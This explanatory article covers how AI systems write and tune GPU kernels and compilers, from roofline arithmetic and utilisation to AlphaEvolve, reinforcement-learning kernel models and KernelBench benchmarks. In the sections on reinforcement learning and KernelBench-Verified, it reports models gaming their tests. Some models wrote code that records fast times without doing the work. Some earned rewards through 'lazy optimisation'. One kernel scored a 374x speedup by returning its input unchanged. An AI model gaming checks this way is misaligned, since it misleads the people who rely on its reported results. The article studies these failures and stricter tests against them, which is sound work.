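# Compute efficiency gains from AI-written low-level code and their safety implications

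## What is low-level code, and why does it decide how much work a chip does?

Low-level code is software that controls in detail how a computer chip works, including which numbers it loads, where it keeps them and in what order it processes them. In AI, the term mostly means GPU kernels, compilers and the infrastructure that spreads a training run over thousands of chips. Specialist engineers once wrote nearly all of this code by hand, but AI systems now write and tune part of it. Faster code gets more work out of chips that a company already owns, which affects AI safety and governance as well as electricity bills. It could bring more capable models sooner and weaken rules that rely on counting computation. AI-written code could also put errors into software that many people depend on. How serious these effects are depends first on how much more work the hardware can do with better code.

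### From a PyTorch model to the chip

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many small calculations at once. *How to Think About GPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a modern GPU as a set of compute cores that specialise in multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), with fast memory attached. NVIDIA calls these cores streaming multiprocessors, and its H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 132 of them. Matrix multiplication makes up nearly all of a neural network's arithmetic. Horace He's *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles* (2022) cites a count for BERT, an early language model, in which it accounted for 99.8%.

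Researchers usually describe a model in PyTorch, a Python library, rather than program the chip themselves. When the program reaches a line that adds two matrices, Python looks up what "add" means for those objects. PyTorch checks details such as the number format and which device holds the data, then picks a kernel and launches it. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, or a few joined together, in parallel on a GPU or similar chip. According to NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, a launch starts many threads, often millions, that run the same code and are grouped into blocks. Each block runs on a single multiprocessor, and the result must generally be correct whatever order the blocks run in.

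For common operations, the kernel usually comes from a vendor library, a collection of ready-made kernels that the chip's maker has tuned. NVIDIA's library for matrix operations is cuBLAS. PyTorch calls it internally, so a researcher can use its kernels by writing one line of Python, without seeing the engineering behind them. cuBLAS contains several families of kernels for the same matrix multiplication and chooses among them by matrix shape, number format and chip (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026, *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*).

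A compiler is a program that translates code into instructions the chip can run. According to NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform*, the compiler first turns C++ code into PTX, an assembly language that isn't tied to a particular chip, and then turns the PTX into a binary for a specific version of the hardware. A binary for one major version will not run on another, but a newer chip's driver can translate the PTX into a new binary.

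PyTorch also has its own compiler, which works at a higher level. In its ordinary "eager" mode, PyTorch runs operations one at a time, which is flexible but slow. UW PLSE's *How does torch.compile work?* (2025) presents the function torch.compile as an attempt to speed this up. The function captures part of the program and generates new kernels for it. PyTorch's documentation describes Triton, a kernel-writing language from OpenAI, as the key building block for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips.

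### Memory traffic and the roofline rule

A kernel can be slow even when its arithmetic is trivial, because the chip has to move data between memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of main memory, which sits outside the multiprocessors and delivers 3.35 terabytes per second. According to Baseten's *GPU Architecture*, the multiprocessors also share a closer 50-megabyte cache, and each has 256 kilobytes of fast memory inside it. The registers are closest and hold the values that a single thread is working on. The nearer the memory, the faster and smaller it is. Horace He compares the arrangement to a factory with a warehouse across town, where enlarging the factory doesn't help if the lorries can't keep up.

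Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, turned this into a rule that engineers still use:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × FLOP per byte)

FLOP is a count of arithmetic operations, and FLOP/s is how many the chip does per second. "FLOP per byte" is the number of operations a kernel performs for each byte it moves to or from main memory. An H100 peaks at about 989 TFLOP/s (989 trillion operations per second) in BF16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits, and its main memory can move about 3.35 TB (trillion bytes) per second. Dividing 989 by 3.35 gives a threshold of about 295 FLOP per byte. A kernel below the threshold is memory-bound, meaning that memory speed limits how fast it runs, and a kernel above it is compute-bound, meaning that arithmetic speed does.

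Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion. The two inputs and the output together occupy about 101 million bytes in BF16, so if the kernel moves each number to or from memory only once, it does 1,365 FLOP per byte. This is well above the threshold of 295, so the multiplication is compute-bound. At peak speed it would take 0.14 milliseconds.

The next step is often ReLU, which replaces every negative number in the result with zero. ReLU does one operation for every two bytes read and two written, or 0.25 FLOP per byte. By the rule, it can run at 0.84 TFLOP/s at most, less than a thousandth of the chip's peak. It does about one eight-thousandth as much arithmetic as the product but takes 0.02 milliseconds, a seventh of the product's time.

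Matrix products can be memory-bound too. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* shows that when a batch of data is multiplied by a much larger matrix of model weights, the FLOP per byte roughly equals the number of tokens (word pieces) in the batch. An H100 therefore needs about 300 tokens at once to reach its turning point. A chatbot reads a prompt all at once but writes its answer one token at a time. In one case modeled by *MLSYSIM* (2026), reading ran at about 7,066 tokens per second and writing at about 48. Operators can raise the writing rate by serving many users in one batch, but only up to a point, because the chip also has to read each conversation's stored context from memory.

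### How programmers make a kernel faster

Joining operations, which engineers call fusion, removes ReLU's extra trip to main memory, because the matrix-product kernel applies ReLU before it writes its result. Horace He gives the example of taking the cosine of a cosine. Two separate kernels make four trips to memory and a fused kernel makes two, so the fused kernel runs twice as fast. On an A100, the H100's predecessor, he found that a fused kernel could double every number dozens of times before its running time rose noticeably, because the arithmetic units had been idle. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *KernelBench-Verified* that fusion does little for work that is already compute-bound.

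A kernel can approach the figure of 1,365 FLOP per byte only by tiling. A naive kernel fetches a whole row and a whole column for each output, and does about half an operation per byte. A tiled kernel loads small blocks of both matrices into fast memory and reuses them for many outputs. With square tiles, the FLOP per byte is half the tile's side, so tiles of 128 by 128 give 64. Reaching 295 through tile size alone would take tiles about 590 on a side, which are too big for one multiprocessor's memory. Fast kernels therefore also schedule neighbouring tiles close together so that they share data through the larger cache.

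Tensor cores are circuits inside each multiprocessor that multiply small tiles in a single instruction. According to Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA, an H100's tensor cores perform 4,096 operations per clock cycle in a 16-bit format, while its ordinary cores perform 256 in a 32-bit format. A kernel that doesn't use the tensor cores leaves most of the chip's computing capacity idle. Tensor cores work on tiles of fixed size, so when a matrix doesn't divide evenly, the kernel pads it with zeros and multiplies those too. The resulting waste was at most about 12% for matrices of size 4,096 and up, but could exceed 50% for those under 512.

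The remaining method is to use a smaller number format. Fewer bits mean less traffic and faster arithmetic, at the price of coarser rounding.

| Number format | Bytes per number in memory | H100 peak (TFLOP/s) | Turning point (FLOP per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary cores | 4 | 67 | 20 |
| TF32, tensor cores | 4 | 495 | 148 |
| BF16, tensor cores | 2 | 989 | 295 |
| FP8, tensor cores | 1 | 1,979 | 591 |

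The tensor-core peaks here are half of those on NVIDIA's product page, which apply only when the chip can skip a regular pattern of zeros in the data. TF32 keeps 32-bit numbers in memory but rounds them before multiplying. Moving from BF16 to FP8 can double the speed on either side of the turning point, if the model tolerates the rounding.

These methods interact, and combining them well has taken experts years. The standard example is FlashAttention, a kernel that fuses and tiles the attention step of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well AI models write kernels, notes that FlashAttention appeared five years after the Transformer. Adapting it to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, took two years from Hopper's release. Such delays are a large part of the case for automating the work.

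### Utilisation and the length of a training run

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s that goes into the model's own arithmetic. Engineers also call it MFU, for model FLOPs utilisation. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) calculates it by dividing the model FLOP/s observed in a run by the combined peak FLOP/s of all the chips in the run. Arithmetic that a program repeats to save memory does not count. For training, a common estimate of the model's own arithmetic is 6 FLOP per token for each parameter (adjustable number) the model uses.

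Sevilla, Heim and colleagues estimate the compute behind a model by multiplying training time, number of chips, peak FLOP/s and utilisation. Turned round, the same relation gives the time:

training time = total FLOP / (chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation)

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 H100s in BF16 would take about 12 days at full utilisation, 29 days at 40% and 59 days at 20%.

Real runs fall towards the slow end. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, puts large training runs at around 30–50%. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 38–43% for Meta's training on up to 16,000 H100s. Pedersen and colleagues found an average of about 20% over two weeks across a group of NVIDIA's own large clusters, well below the 35–50% they would have considered healthy. On B300 chips, a newer NVIDIA design, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% for steady running and 18% when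 the slow warm-up after restarts is included.

The B300 figure shows how much of a hardware upgrade can go to waste. The chip's BF16 peak is 2,250 TFLOP/s, more than twice the H100's. At 21% of that peak, each B300 does about 470 TFLOP/s of useful work, only a sixth more than the roughly 405 TFLOP/s each H100 did for Llama 3 at 41%. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in design, but it fits the view in *MLSYSIM* that the gap between peak and achieved speed is typically larger than the gap between hardware generations.

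Better code cannot bring a chip all the way to its advertised speed. How To Scale Your Model says an H100 can usually reach 80–85% of its advertised peak, so without changing number format, a run at 40% could at most roughly double its speed, and a run at 20% could roughly quadruple it. Some of the lost time has little to do with kernels, because chips also wait for the network, for data and for restarts after failures. Utilisation is also a poor measure of memory-bound work, because a chatbot writing for a single user will have utilisation close to zero however good its kernels are.

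Published utilisation figures can be misleading. Pedersen and colleagues found a job with a reported utilisation of 54% when the chips' own counters showed 26%, because the software had miscounted the model's FLOP. The figure also depends on which number format's peak speed is used as the baseline. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures training in a 4-bit format against the BF16 peak, so utilisation can exceed 100%.

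### Better chips, higher utilisation and algorithmic progress

Progress can happen in each term of the training-time formula. Better chips raise peak FLOP/s. Pedersen and colleagues put the 16-bit tensor-core peak at 125 TFLOP/s for NVIDIA's V100 and 989 for the H100, an eightfold rise. Low-level code mostly raises utilisation. Algorithmic progress lets a developer reach the same model ability with fewer FLOP, which shrinks the total at the top of the fraction. Compute thresholds, the legal limits above which a developer takes on extra duties, are also based on that total.

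Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates gains of four to eight times a year, depending on the method and the family of models, with some intervals running from one to ten. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold over a decade, or a little under threefold a year, but argues that the gain depends heavily on scale and may have been only 20-fold over the same period for very small training runs. For the strongest models, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most of the improvement to growth in training compute, which rose nearly 5,000-fold across its sample. A two- to fourfold gain in utilisation is modest compared with any of these numbers, and a developer can make it only once. Epoch AI's *training compute decomposition* left utilisation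 out of its account of what drove the growth in training compute, citing the small sample and the size of the trend.

A faster kernel usually performs the same calculation in less time, though some changes do more than that. A smaller number format also changes the chip's peak speed, and a kernel like FlashAttention can make it practical to train a model design that nobody would otherwise have trained. Suppose one kernel takes up 10% of a training run and an AI system makes it twice as fast. The run becomes 5% shorter, and utilisation rises from 40% to about 42%. The finished model has the same abilities unless the developer uses the saved chip time for a longer run or more experiments.

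## How do AI systems write and tune kernels and compilers?

An AI system usually speeds up a kernel by writing a version, running it on a real chip, and using the measurements to improve the next version. Systems differ mainly in how they choose what to try next. Some follow a fixed search procedure, some rely on a model trained for the job, and some give the whole problem to general coding agents. Researchers have begun to apply the same methods to compilers.

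### The loop from reference code to faster kernel

*AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes et al., 2026) describes a typical version of the loop, built around OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The system translates a kernel written in Triton into PTX, NVIDIA's assembly language. The model first reads the reference code and the details that must stay fixed, such as the array sizes, the number of threads and the exact GPU. It also gets a template with the right function name and arguments, so that existing software can launch the kernel it writes. Then it writes a complete first version.

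An assembler turns that version into a binary, and another tool checks it for unsafe behaviour, such as threads interfering with each other's data. The system then runs the new kernel and the reference on the same random inputs and compares the results. The test allows a small tolerance because adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding. The inputs deliberately include difficult cases, such as numbers large enough to overflow the format, or numbers so close together that subtracting them loses most of the precision.

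If the kernel passes, the system times it on an otherwise idle GPU and runs a profiler, NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, which records what the chip was doing. A profile might show that the tensor cores sat idle while data arrived from memory. The model uses the profile to identify the main bottleneck and plan a fix, which can range from changing a few instructions to dividing work differently among threads. Several more copies of the model, called subagents, then carry out the plan independently. A candidate goes into the next round only if it assembles, passes the checks and runs faster. The loop repeats until the budget runs out, which in repeated trials was about $15 of model use for a hard kernel and $1 for an easy one.

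According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which announced a coding agent of that name, such an agent is particularly useful where progress can be measured clearly and systematically. Kernels fit that description unusually well because each attempt can be timed and its output compared with that of the reference code, so nobody has to judge it by hand.

An attempt at a single kernel can also plausibly get its score within seconds, even with assembly and testing. At best, an H100 takes 0.14 milliseconds for the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix product worked out earlier, so a thousand timed runs would take about 0.14 seconds. By contrast, a researcher who changes a model's design may have to train the model before learning whether the change helped.

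However, the score is only as reliable as the tests. Wrong code can pass a finite set of test inputs, and models have written code that records a fast time without doing the required computation.

### Evolutionary search: AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve runs the loop on a population of programs. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate and returns its scores. AlphaEvolve stores past programs and their scores in a database. In each round, the prompt sampler builds a prompt from some of them, and two Gemini models propose new programs. The evaluator runs and scores these programs, and AlphaEvolve adds the results to the database. Google DeepMind used its fastest model, Gemini Flash, to cover a wide range of ideas, and its most powerful one, Gemini Pro, for deeper suggestions.

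According to the system's white paper (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the user marks which blocks of code may change. Each prompt contains several earlier programs with their scores, and often written background on the problem. The models usually respond with edits to an existing program. Evaluation can run in stages, so that a candidate that fails a small test never reaches one that needs more compute.

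AlphaEvolve keeps its database of programs varied because a search that always built on the current fastest kernel could get stuck. A good design may start out slow. For example, a kernel reorganised around larger tiles might lose time until a later edit fixes the way it loads them. AlphaEvolve maintains this variety partly by running separate populations that exchange members only occasionally, and its prompts draw on different approaches as well as on the fastest programs.

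AlphaEvolve tuned a matrix multiplication kernel used in Gemini by evolving the rule that decides how to divide a large product into tiles. It did not change the arithmetic. The team collected matrix shapes from real use, scored each candidate rule on half of them, and used the other half to check that the winning rule worked on shapes the search had not seen. Google DeepMind says the system cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments, and that the new rule slightly shortened Gemini's training.

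A search can store lessons as well as programs. In *AccelOpt*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues gave their agents a memory of lessons drawn from pairs of slow and fast kernels that the system had encountered earlier. The agents wrote kernels for Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, without expert advice on how to optimise for it. Not needing such advice is most useful on new chips, for which there is little good code to imitate.

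### Reinforcement learning: Kevin, Dr. Kernel and CUDA Agent

Unlike evolutionary search, which leaves the model unchanged, reinforcement learning uses the test results to adjust the model's weights so that it writes better kernels to begin with. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the reward, because training strengthens any behaviour that raises it.

An early example was Kevin, a model that Baronio, Marsella and colleagues trained to write kernels (*Kevin*, July 2025). They started with QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it on tasks from KernelBench. A correct kernel scored 0.3 plus its speedup, and an incorrect one scored zero. Earlier training of this kind mostly gave the model one try per task, but Kevin had several turns to write a kernel, receive the compiler errors or the timing, and try again.

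If each turn earned only the score of its own kernel, training would discourage useful but unfinished steps. The researchers therefore credited each turn with its own score plus 0.4 of the next turn's score, 0.16 of the one after that, and so on. Suppose Kevin's first attempt doesn't compile, but the second is correct and has a speedup of 1.5. The second kernel scores 1.8, and the failed first attempt still earns 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72. Training raised the share of correct kernels from 56% to 82% and the average speedup over ordinary PyTorch from 0.53 to 1.10, so the trained model's kernels were only slightly faster than ordinary PyTorch on average.

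*Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found two faults in this style of training, one of them statistical. A common method called GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and credits each attempt with its score minus the group's average. The average includes the attempt itself, which shrinks the credit. If four attempts score 3, 1, 1 and 1, the average is 1.5 and the best attempt gets a credit of 1.5, but it would get 2 if compared with only the other three. The credit shrinks by a quarter with four attempts and by half with two, so turns with fewer attempts to compare have too little influence on the model. Dr. Kernel compares attempts turn by turn and leaves each one out of its own average.

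The other fault is what they call lazy optimisation, in which a model writes a correct kernel for a trivial step and leaves the slow steps to PyTorch. This reliably earns a reward but saves almost no time. Liu and colleagues used a profiler to measure the share of total running time spent in the model's own kernels, and gave larger rewards for larger shares. They also filtered out many training examples in which the share was small. On KernelBench's middle level, 31.6% of the kernels from their 14-billion-parameter model ran at least 1.2 times as fast as the PyTorch reference, compared with 28.6% for GPT-5, a much larger general model.

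*CUDA Agent* (2026), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trains a model that works as a coding agent, with tools for compiling, testing and profiling. It doesn't use the speedup itself as the reward. It pays in steps:

| Result of the attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fails the correctness check | −1 |
| Correct, but not more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch | 1 |
| More than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch only | 2 |
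| More than 5% faster than both ordinary PyTorch and torch.compile | 3 |

Raw speedup makes a poor reward because it depends as much on the baseline as on the new kernel. Suppose one task comes with a wasteful reference that an obvious change makes 20 times faster, while another is a well-tuned matrix product that can be made only 1.1 times faster. A model rewarded for raw speedup would learn mostly from the easy task, although the hard one takes more skill. Timings also vary from run to run, and a few outliers could outweigh everything else. Fixed reward steps limit both problems, and the 5% margin prevents most timing noise from being rewarded. The drawback is that the model gets no extra reward for larger speedups, so a kernel 6% faster than both baselines gets the same reward of 3 as one that runs three times as fast.

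### Teams of general coding agents

General coding agents can work on more than a single kernel without special training. Together AI, a company that runs AI models for customers, uses them in a system called Together Compiler. Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* describes how the agents rewrite and fuse the kernels in a model's forward pass, the calculations that turn an input into an output. The company says the result is 28% faster on one small model than hand-written megakernels, which are very large kernels that do the work of many ordinary ones in a single launch.

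Together also found that several attempts to help its agents made them perform worse, as Barber (2026) summarises in *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*. Agents that started with expert-written strategies did worse than agents given the plain instruction that Barber uses as his title. Access to a "knowledge hub" lowered the speedup by 25–31% for the same optimisation time. Tools that engineers had built for research and logging also slowed the agents down, because the agents spent up to 43% of their tool calls working out how these systems worked.

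Time is probably part of the explanation, because Together compared the knowledge hub over a fixed period, and an agent that is reading documents isn't testing kernels. Expert strategies may also narrow the search to approaches that suited older code. AccelOpt's memory may have had a different effect because its agents built it from their own trials, on a chip with far less published code than NVIDIA's. Advice may help more when a model knows little about the hardware.

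Together's engineers still contributed a good deal, mostly to measurement. They built a multi-tier test system that evened out the variation between forward passes and let agents swap in new kernels quickly. They also wrote a cost model for ways of splitting an AI model across chips. It ranks the options using calculations and a few measurements, so the expensive agents work only on the promising ones. Barber, who works at Meta, observes that the failed approaches resemble the standard advice for using agents from about six months earlier. The finding may therefore hold only for the current generation of agents.

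When Stuart Sul and Chris Ré's group at Stanford wrote megakernels in 2025, the code was too complicated to hold in their heads, so they built an abstraction layer to hide some of the detail. They still spent a couple of months debugging race conditions and deadlocks, in which threads interfere with each other or wait for each other forever. *Retire the Abstractions* (Sul and Ré, 2026) describes how they then built a megakernel for a mixture-of-experts model without that layer, using agents to help them work through the complexity directly. Such a model sends each token through only part of the network. Sul and Ré conclude that special languages for writing GPU kernels are becoming obsolete. However, this is one project, run by people who had already solved much of the problem by hand and knew what to ask for.

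### Letting a model do the compiler's work

A compiler makes many separate decisions, and a model can take over some of them. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) groups attempts to do this by what the model changes. Compilers improve code in a series of steps called passes, and a system called LLM Compiler predicts which sequence of passes will produce code with the fewest instructions. CompilerGPT gives a model the compiler's report on what it did and prompts the model to rewrite the source program.

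Magellan combines a coding agent with evolutionary search to write new heuristics for LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit. One such heuristic determines which values to keep in registers. The new heuristics are ordinary compiler code, so users don't have to run a model each time they compile. The survey's most autonomous example is VibeTensor, a PyTorch-style library with its own GPU runtime. Coding agents wrote it under high-level human guidance, and the project relied mainly on builds and tests to check it.

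Costa and colleagues removed more of the compiler than most researchers have. Triton normally translates a kernel into PTX through several internal representations, each with hand-written passes. In their system, GPT-6 Astra reads the Triton source and writes the PTX directly. NVIDIA's software still turns the PTX into a binary, and each result is valid for only one set of array sizes on one type of GPU. The team tested twelve common kernels on three NVIDIA chips, the L40S, H100 and B200, and tuned the Triton versions first to make the baseline strong.

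| Operation | Speedup over tuned Triton |
|---|---|
| ReLU and three similar functions | within about 1% of Triton |
| Matrix times vector | 0.98–1.15 |
| Softmax (turns scores into proportions) | 1.08–1.29 |
| Matrix product, FP16 | 0.83 on H100, about 1.00 on the others |
| Matrix product, FP8 | 1.61 on H100, 1.15 on L40S, about 1.00 on B200 |
| Convolution (slides small filters over an image) | 1.17–2.23 |

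ReLU is memory-bound, and Triton already handles it well, so there was almost nothing to gain. The large gains came where the model could reorganise the calculation. In a convolution, neighbouring positions of the filter cover many of the same pixels. Triton fetched these pixels repeatedly, while the model's kernel loaded them once and reused them. To add up the rows of a table, the model's kernel multiplied the table by a column of ones, so that the tensor cores could compute the sums as a matrix product. Among ten kernels from recent machine-learning papers, the largest speedup was 3.34x, for BitDelta, which stores some weights as single bits. The model's kernel unpacked the bits straight into the form the tensor cores need.

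Some of these figures overstate the method's typical speedup, because Costa and colleagues report the best kernel they found. Over five runs of the B200 convolution, the average speedup was 2.00 and the best was 2.23, which is the top of the range in the table. Over five runs of FlashAttention, speedups ranged from 1.08 to 1.37 and averaged 1.24. Most of the other figures for common kernels come from a single run.

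GPT-6 Astra may have seen many of these kernels during training, so the team also tested it on code it could not have memorised. They generated random kernels of about 150 lines with no recognisable algorithm, and the model produced correct PTX for every one. They also added misleading clues, such as a kernel named ReLU with comments that specified a different function, GELU, and the model followed what the code actually did. These tests are good evidence that it can translate unfamiliar code correctly, but they don't show that it can make such code fast.

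AI systems have only recently matched Triton's speed on an FP16 matrix product. Given the same budget, GPT-5.4 reached 0.73 of Triton's speed, GPT-5.5 reached 0.87 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.97. GPT-6 Astra was the first to match it. This comparison covers only one operation, but Triton already compiles that operation very well.

Writing PTX this way costs far more than running a compiler. Triton compiles a kernel in milliseconds, while the model's searches cost up to about $1.50 for simple kernels and roughly $5–12 for convolutions and matrix products. But the developer pays only once. If a GPU costs $3 an hour and a $12 search shortens a kernel's running time by 10%, the search pays for itself after 40 GPU-hours of work on that kernel. A 10,000-GPU cluster that spends a tenth of its time on the kernel would recover the $12 in under three minutes.

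In *LLMs Will Not Replace AI Compilers. They Will Call Them*, Klaiber (2026) argues that models are very unlikely to do production compilation efficiently. A conventional algorithm can plan a program's use of on-chip memory in milliseconds, while a language model performs billions of operations for every token it writes. He compares compiling to video encoding, for which models call an existing program instead of doing the encoding themselves. He also objects that a model's output varies from run to run and is hard to verify. But he expects models to write many kernels and parts of compilers, and to operate existing compiler tools. Costa and colleagues' results are compatible with most of this, because they show only that the extra computation can be worthwhile for a few heavily used kernels.

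Klaiber's worry about correctness is harder to answer. Costa and colleagues tried adding Volta, an existing checker that can prove that two PTX kernels compute the same thing. Volta treats numbers as exact, so its proofs ignore rounding. When the system accepted only kernels that Volta could prove correct, the speedup on the B200 fell from 1.03 to 0.24 for the matrix product and from 1.37 to 0.78 for FlashAttention. Volta didn't support the newer instructions that make modern GPUs fast, so the model had to avoid them.

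The team then extended Volta to cover many of those instructions. It could now verify the model's unrestricted output for ten of the twelve common kernels and six of the ten from recent papers. The extension added 18,000 lines to the 42,000 already in the part of the checker that users have to trust, and a mistake in any of those lines could allow a false proof.

### Do agents still need a compiler's representation?

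Compilers translate source code into an intermediate representation, or IR, a standard form that makes programs easier to analyse and change. If AI agents can write code for the chip directly, engineers have to decide whether an IR is still worth maintaining. TVM and Together Compiler differ on this question.

Apache TVM (2026), an open-source compiler project, introduced a language and compiler called TIRx for kernels written by experts or by agents. The project argues that a compiler can safely hide the hardware's details, as Triton does, when both the hardware and the kernel designs are mature, but that the newest chips and kernels need a different boundary between what the compiler handles and what the author controls. In TIRx, the author controls how the kernel organises its work on the chip. According to Apache TVM's documentation, the compiler still has information about how the kernel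 divides its data into tiles. TIRx leaves out optimisations based on rules of thumb so that it doesn't change an agent's code in ways the agent didn't request. OpenAI's engineers have been removing similar hidden rules from Triton.

In a post of November 2026 that Barber quotes, TVM's developers explain why agents should have such a compiler. Optimising a kernel is a search, and every attempt uses tokens and tool calls. They argue that a shared foundation saves each project's agents from reinventing the same infrastructure, and lets the community write a checker for memory access or synchronisation once and use it on everybody's kernels. They have also defined TVM's IR formally in Lean, a proof checker, so that verification takes few resources. They accept that "we may no longer need a compiler that actually compiles anything", but want to keep the IR as a common language for checking programs.

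Together also expected an IR to help. Its agents, working on complex inference software, spent about 20% of their time reading files to find out which code ran when. The team gave them an expanded version of the IR from Inductor, the part of PyTorch's compiler that generates kernels. According to the passage Barber quotes, agents with unrestricted access to the source code reached higher performance, because even the expanded IR could not express some of the optimisations they found.

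The disagreement is limited, since both teams want strong checks and a shorter search, and both let agents work close to the hardware. Together's result counts against only Inductor's IR, which PyTorch's developers designed for a conventional compiler. TIRx, which Together's comparison didn't include, is meant to give kernel authors control over the kind of detail that Inductor's IR hides. The jobs also differ, since TIRx describes kernels while Together's agents change a whole inference engine, including the code that launches kernels.

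The experience with Volta partly supports both positions. Confining the model to what the checker could handle made its matrix product about four times slower, an extreme case of Together's complaint. But the remedy was 18,000 lines of careful work on the meaning of new instructions, and TVM's developers have a good argument that the field should do such work once and share it. A shared representation will help agents only if its maintainers can keep up with new hardware. If they fall behind, agents will bypass it to get faster kernels, and those kernels will miss its checks.

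## How much faster are AI-written kernels when the comparison is fair?

Published speedups for AI-written kernels range from below 1 to more than 1,000. A speedup is the running time of existing code, the baseline, divided by that of the new kernel, so much of the spread comes from the choice of baseline. A fair comparison needs a baseline that people would actually use, and tests strict enough to exclude kernels that skip part of the work.

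### KernelBench and the fast_p measure

KernelBench, the test that supplied Kevin's training tasks, has 250 tasks in three levels. Level 1 contains 100 single operations, such as a matrix product or a softmax. Level 2 contains 100 short sequences of operations that a programmer could fuse. Level 3 contains 50 complete model designs, such as AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. The model being tested gets PyTorch code with exact array sizes and must return a faster version that computes the same thing. It can choose which operations to replace and which programming language to use. A script then compares the two versions' outputs on five sets of random inputs and times both.

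Ouyang and colleagues wanted one score that covered both correctness and speed:

fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel and a speedup above p) / (all tasks)

Suppose a model attempts four tasks, gets one wrong, and achieves speedups of 0.5, 1.2 and 3 on the others. Its fast_0, the share of correct kernels, is 75%. Its fast_1 is 50%, because two kernels beat the baseline, and its fast_2 is 25%.

In February 2025, the best models matched ordinary PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks when given a single attempt. DeepSeek R1, for example, beat it on 12% of Level 1, 36% of Level 2 and 2% of Level 3, or 49 of the 250 tasks. When models could revise their kernels using error messages and profiles, the shares rose to 43%, 72% and 18%.

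Models have improved a great deal since then, but the early results already showed how much the baseline matters. R1's Level 1 kernels beat ordinary PyTorch on 12% of tasks and torch.compile on 38%, even though torch.compile should have been harder to beat. This is probably because torch.compile adds some overhead to every call, which can outweigh its savings on a small kernel.

A kernel that is 1% faster than the baseline counts as much towards fast_1 as one that is ten times faster, so many later studies report an average speedup instead. They usually use the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n speedups. If one kernel is twice as fast as its baseline and another is half as fast, the geometric mean of their speedups is 1, while the ordinary mean is 1.25. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an ordinary mean of 22.2 and a geometric mean of 2.7 for the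 same Level 2 kernels on an A100. The average speedups below are geometric means unless stated otherwise.

### A stricter baseline and wider tests

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Meta and Stanford published KernelBench-Verified, a stricter version of the benchmark. They tested seven models available in May: GPT-5.5, three Claude models, two Gemini models and Kimi K2.6. Each model wrote five kernels per task without seeing any errors or timings, and the fastest correct one counted. The kernels ran on an H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. The team left out three Level 2 tasks whose correct answer is always zero.

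Changing one PyTorch setting made the baseline faster. KernelBench's PyTorch code multiplies 32-bit numbers on the chip's ordinary cores, but one line of code makes PyTorch round them to TF32 and use the tensor cores, which raises the peak speed of an H100 more than sevenfold. With the setting on, the baseline ran more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of the tasks, mainly those dominated by matrix multiplication.

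KernelBench draws its inputs from between 0 and 1, so a kernel that mishandles negative numbers can pass. Zhang and colleagues ran each kernel on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1, and counted it as correct only if it passed all four tests. They kept the array sizes the same because writing a kernel for one particular size is a legitimate way to make it faster.

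With both changes, the average speedup of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels took about 14% longer than PyTorch. The other six models averaged between 0.47 and 0.80, and no model averaged 1 or more at any level. GPT-5.5 solved 98.4% of the tasks, so correctness was not the main obstacle. It beat PyTorch on 53% of them, but its losses on the rest outweighed those gains.

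The effect of each change depends on the kind of task, as GPT-5.5's average speedups show:

| Tasks | Original test | After one change | After both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, single operations | 1.37 | 1.17 (wider inputs) | 0.90 |
| Level 2, sequences | 1.67 | 0.88 (TF32 baseline) | 0.85 |

The new baseline explains nearly all of the fall at Level 2, where matrix products and convolutions take most of the time. The wider inputs matter more at Level 1, which has many simple operations that TF32 doesn't speed up and that are easy to fake. One Level 1 kernel recorded a 374x speedup by returning its input unchanged, and one such score raises the average of 99 tasks by about 6%.

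Neither the new baseline nor the wider inputs made a difference on 64.8% of the 250 tasks. On 21.2%, only the new baseline did, cutting at least one model's speedup by half or more. On 11.6%, only the wider inputs did, by exposing a kernel that had wrongly passed. Both changes mattered on the remaining 2.4%.

Zhang and colleagues also measured peak memory use, which KernelBench does not measure. A faster kernel that needs more memory may be useless if the model no longer fits on the chip. GPT-5.5's kernels used less memory than PyTorch on 82% of Level 1 tasks, 64% of Level 2 and 36% of Level 3. Overall, 28% of its correct kernels used more. At Level 3, they needed about 14% more memory on average.

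Fusion often saves memory even where it saves little time, because the chip doesn't have to store intermediate results. Some attempted optimisations made both memory use and speed worse. For a small neural network, Gemini 3 Flash stored rearranged copies of the weights to avoid rearranging them on every run, but cuBLAS already handled the rearrangement with almost no overhead. The new version used 1.81 times as much memory and ran at about a quarter of PyTorch's speed.

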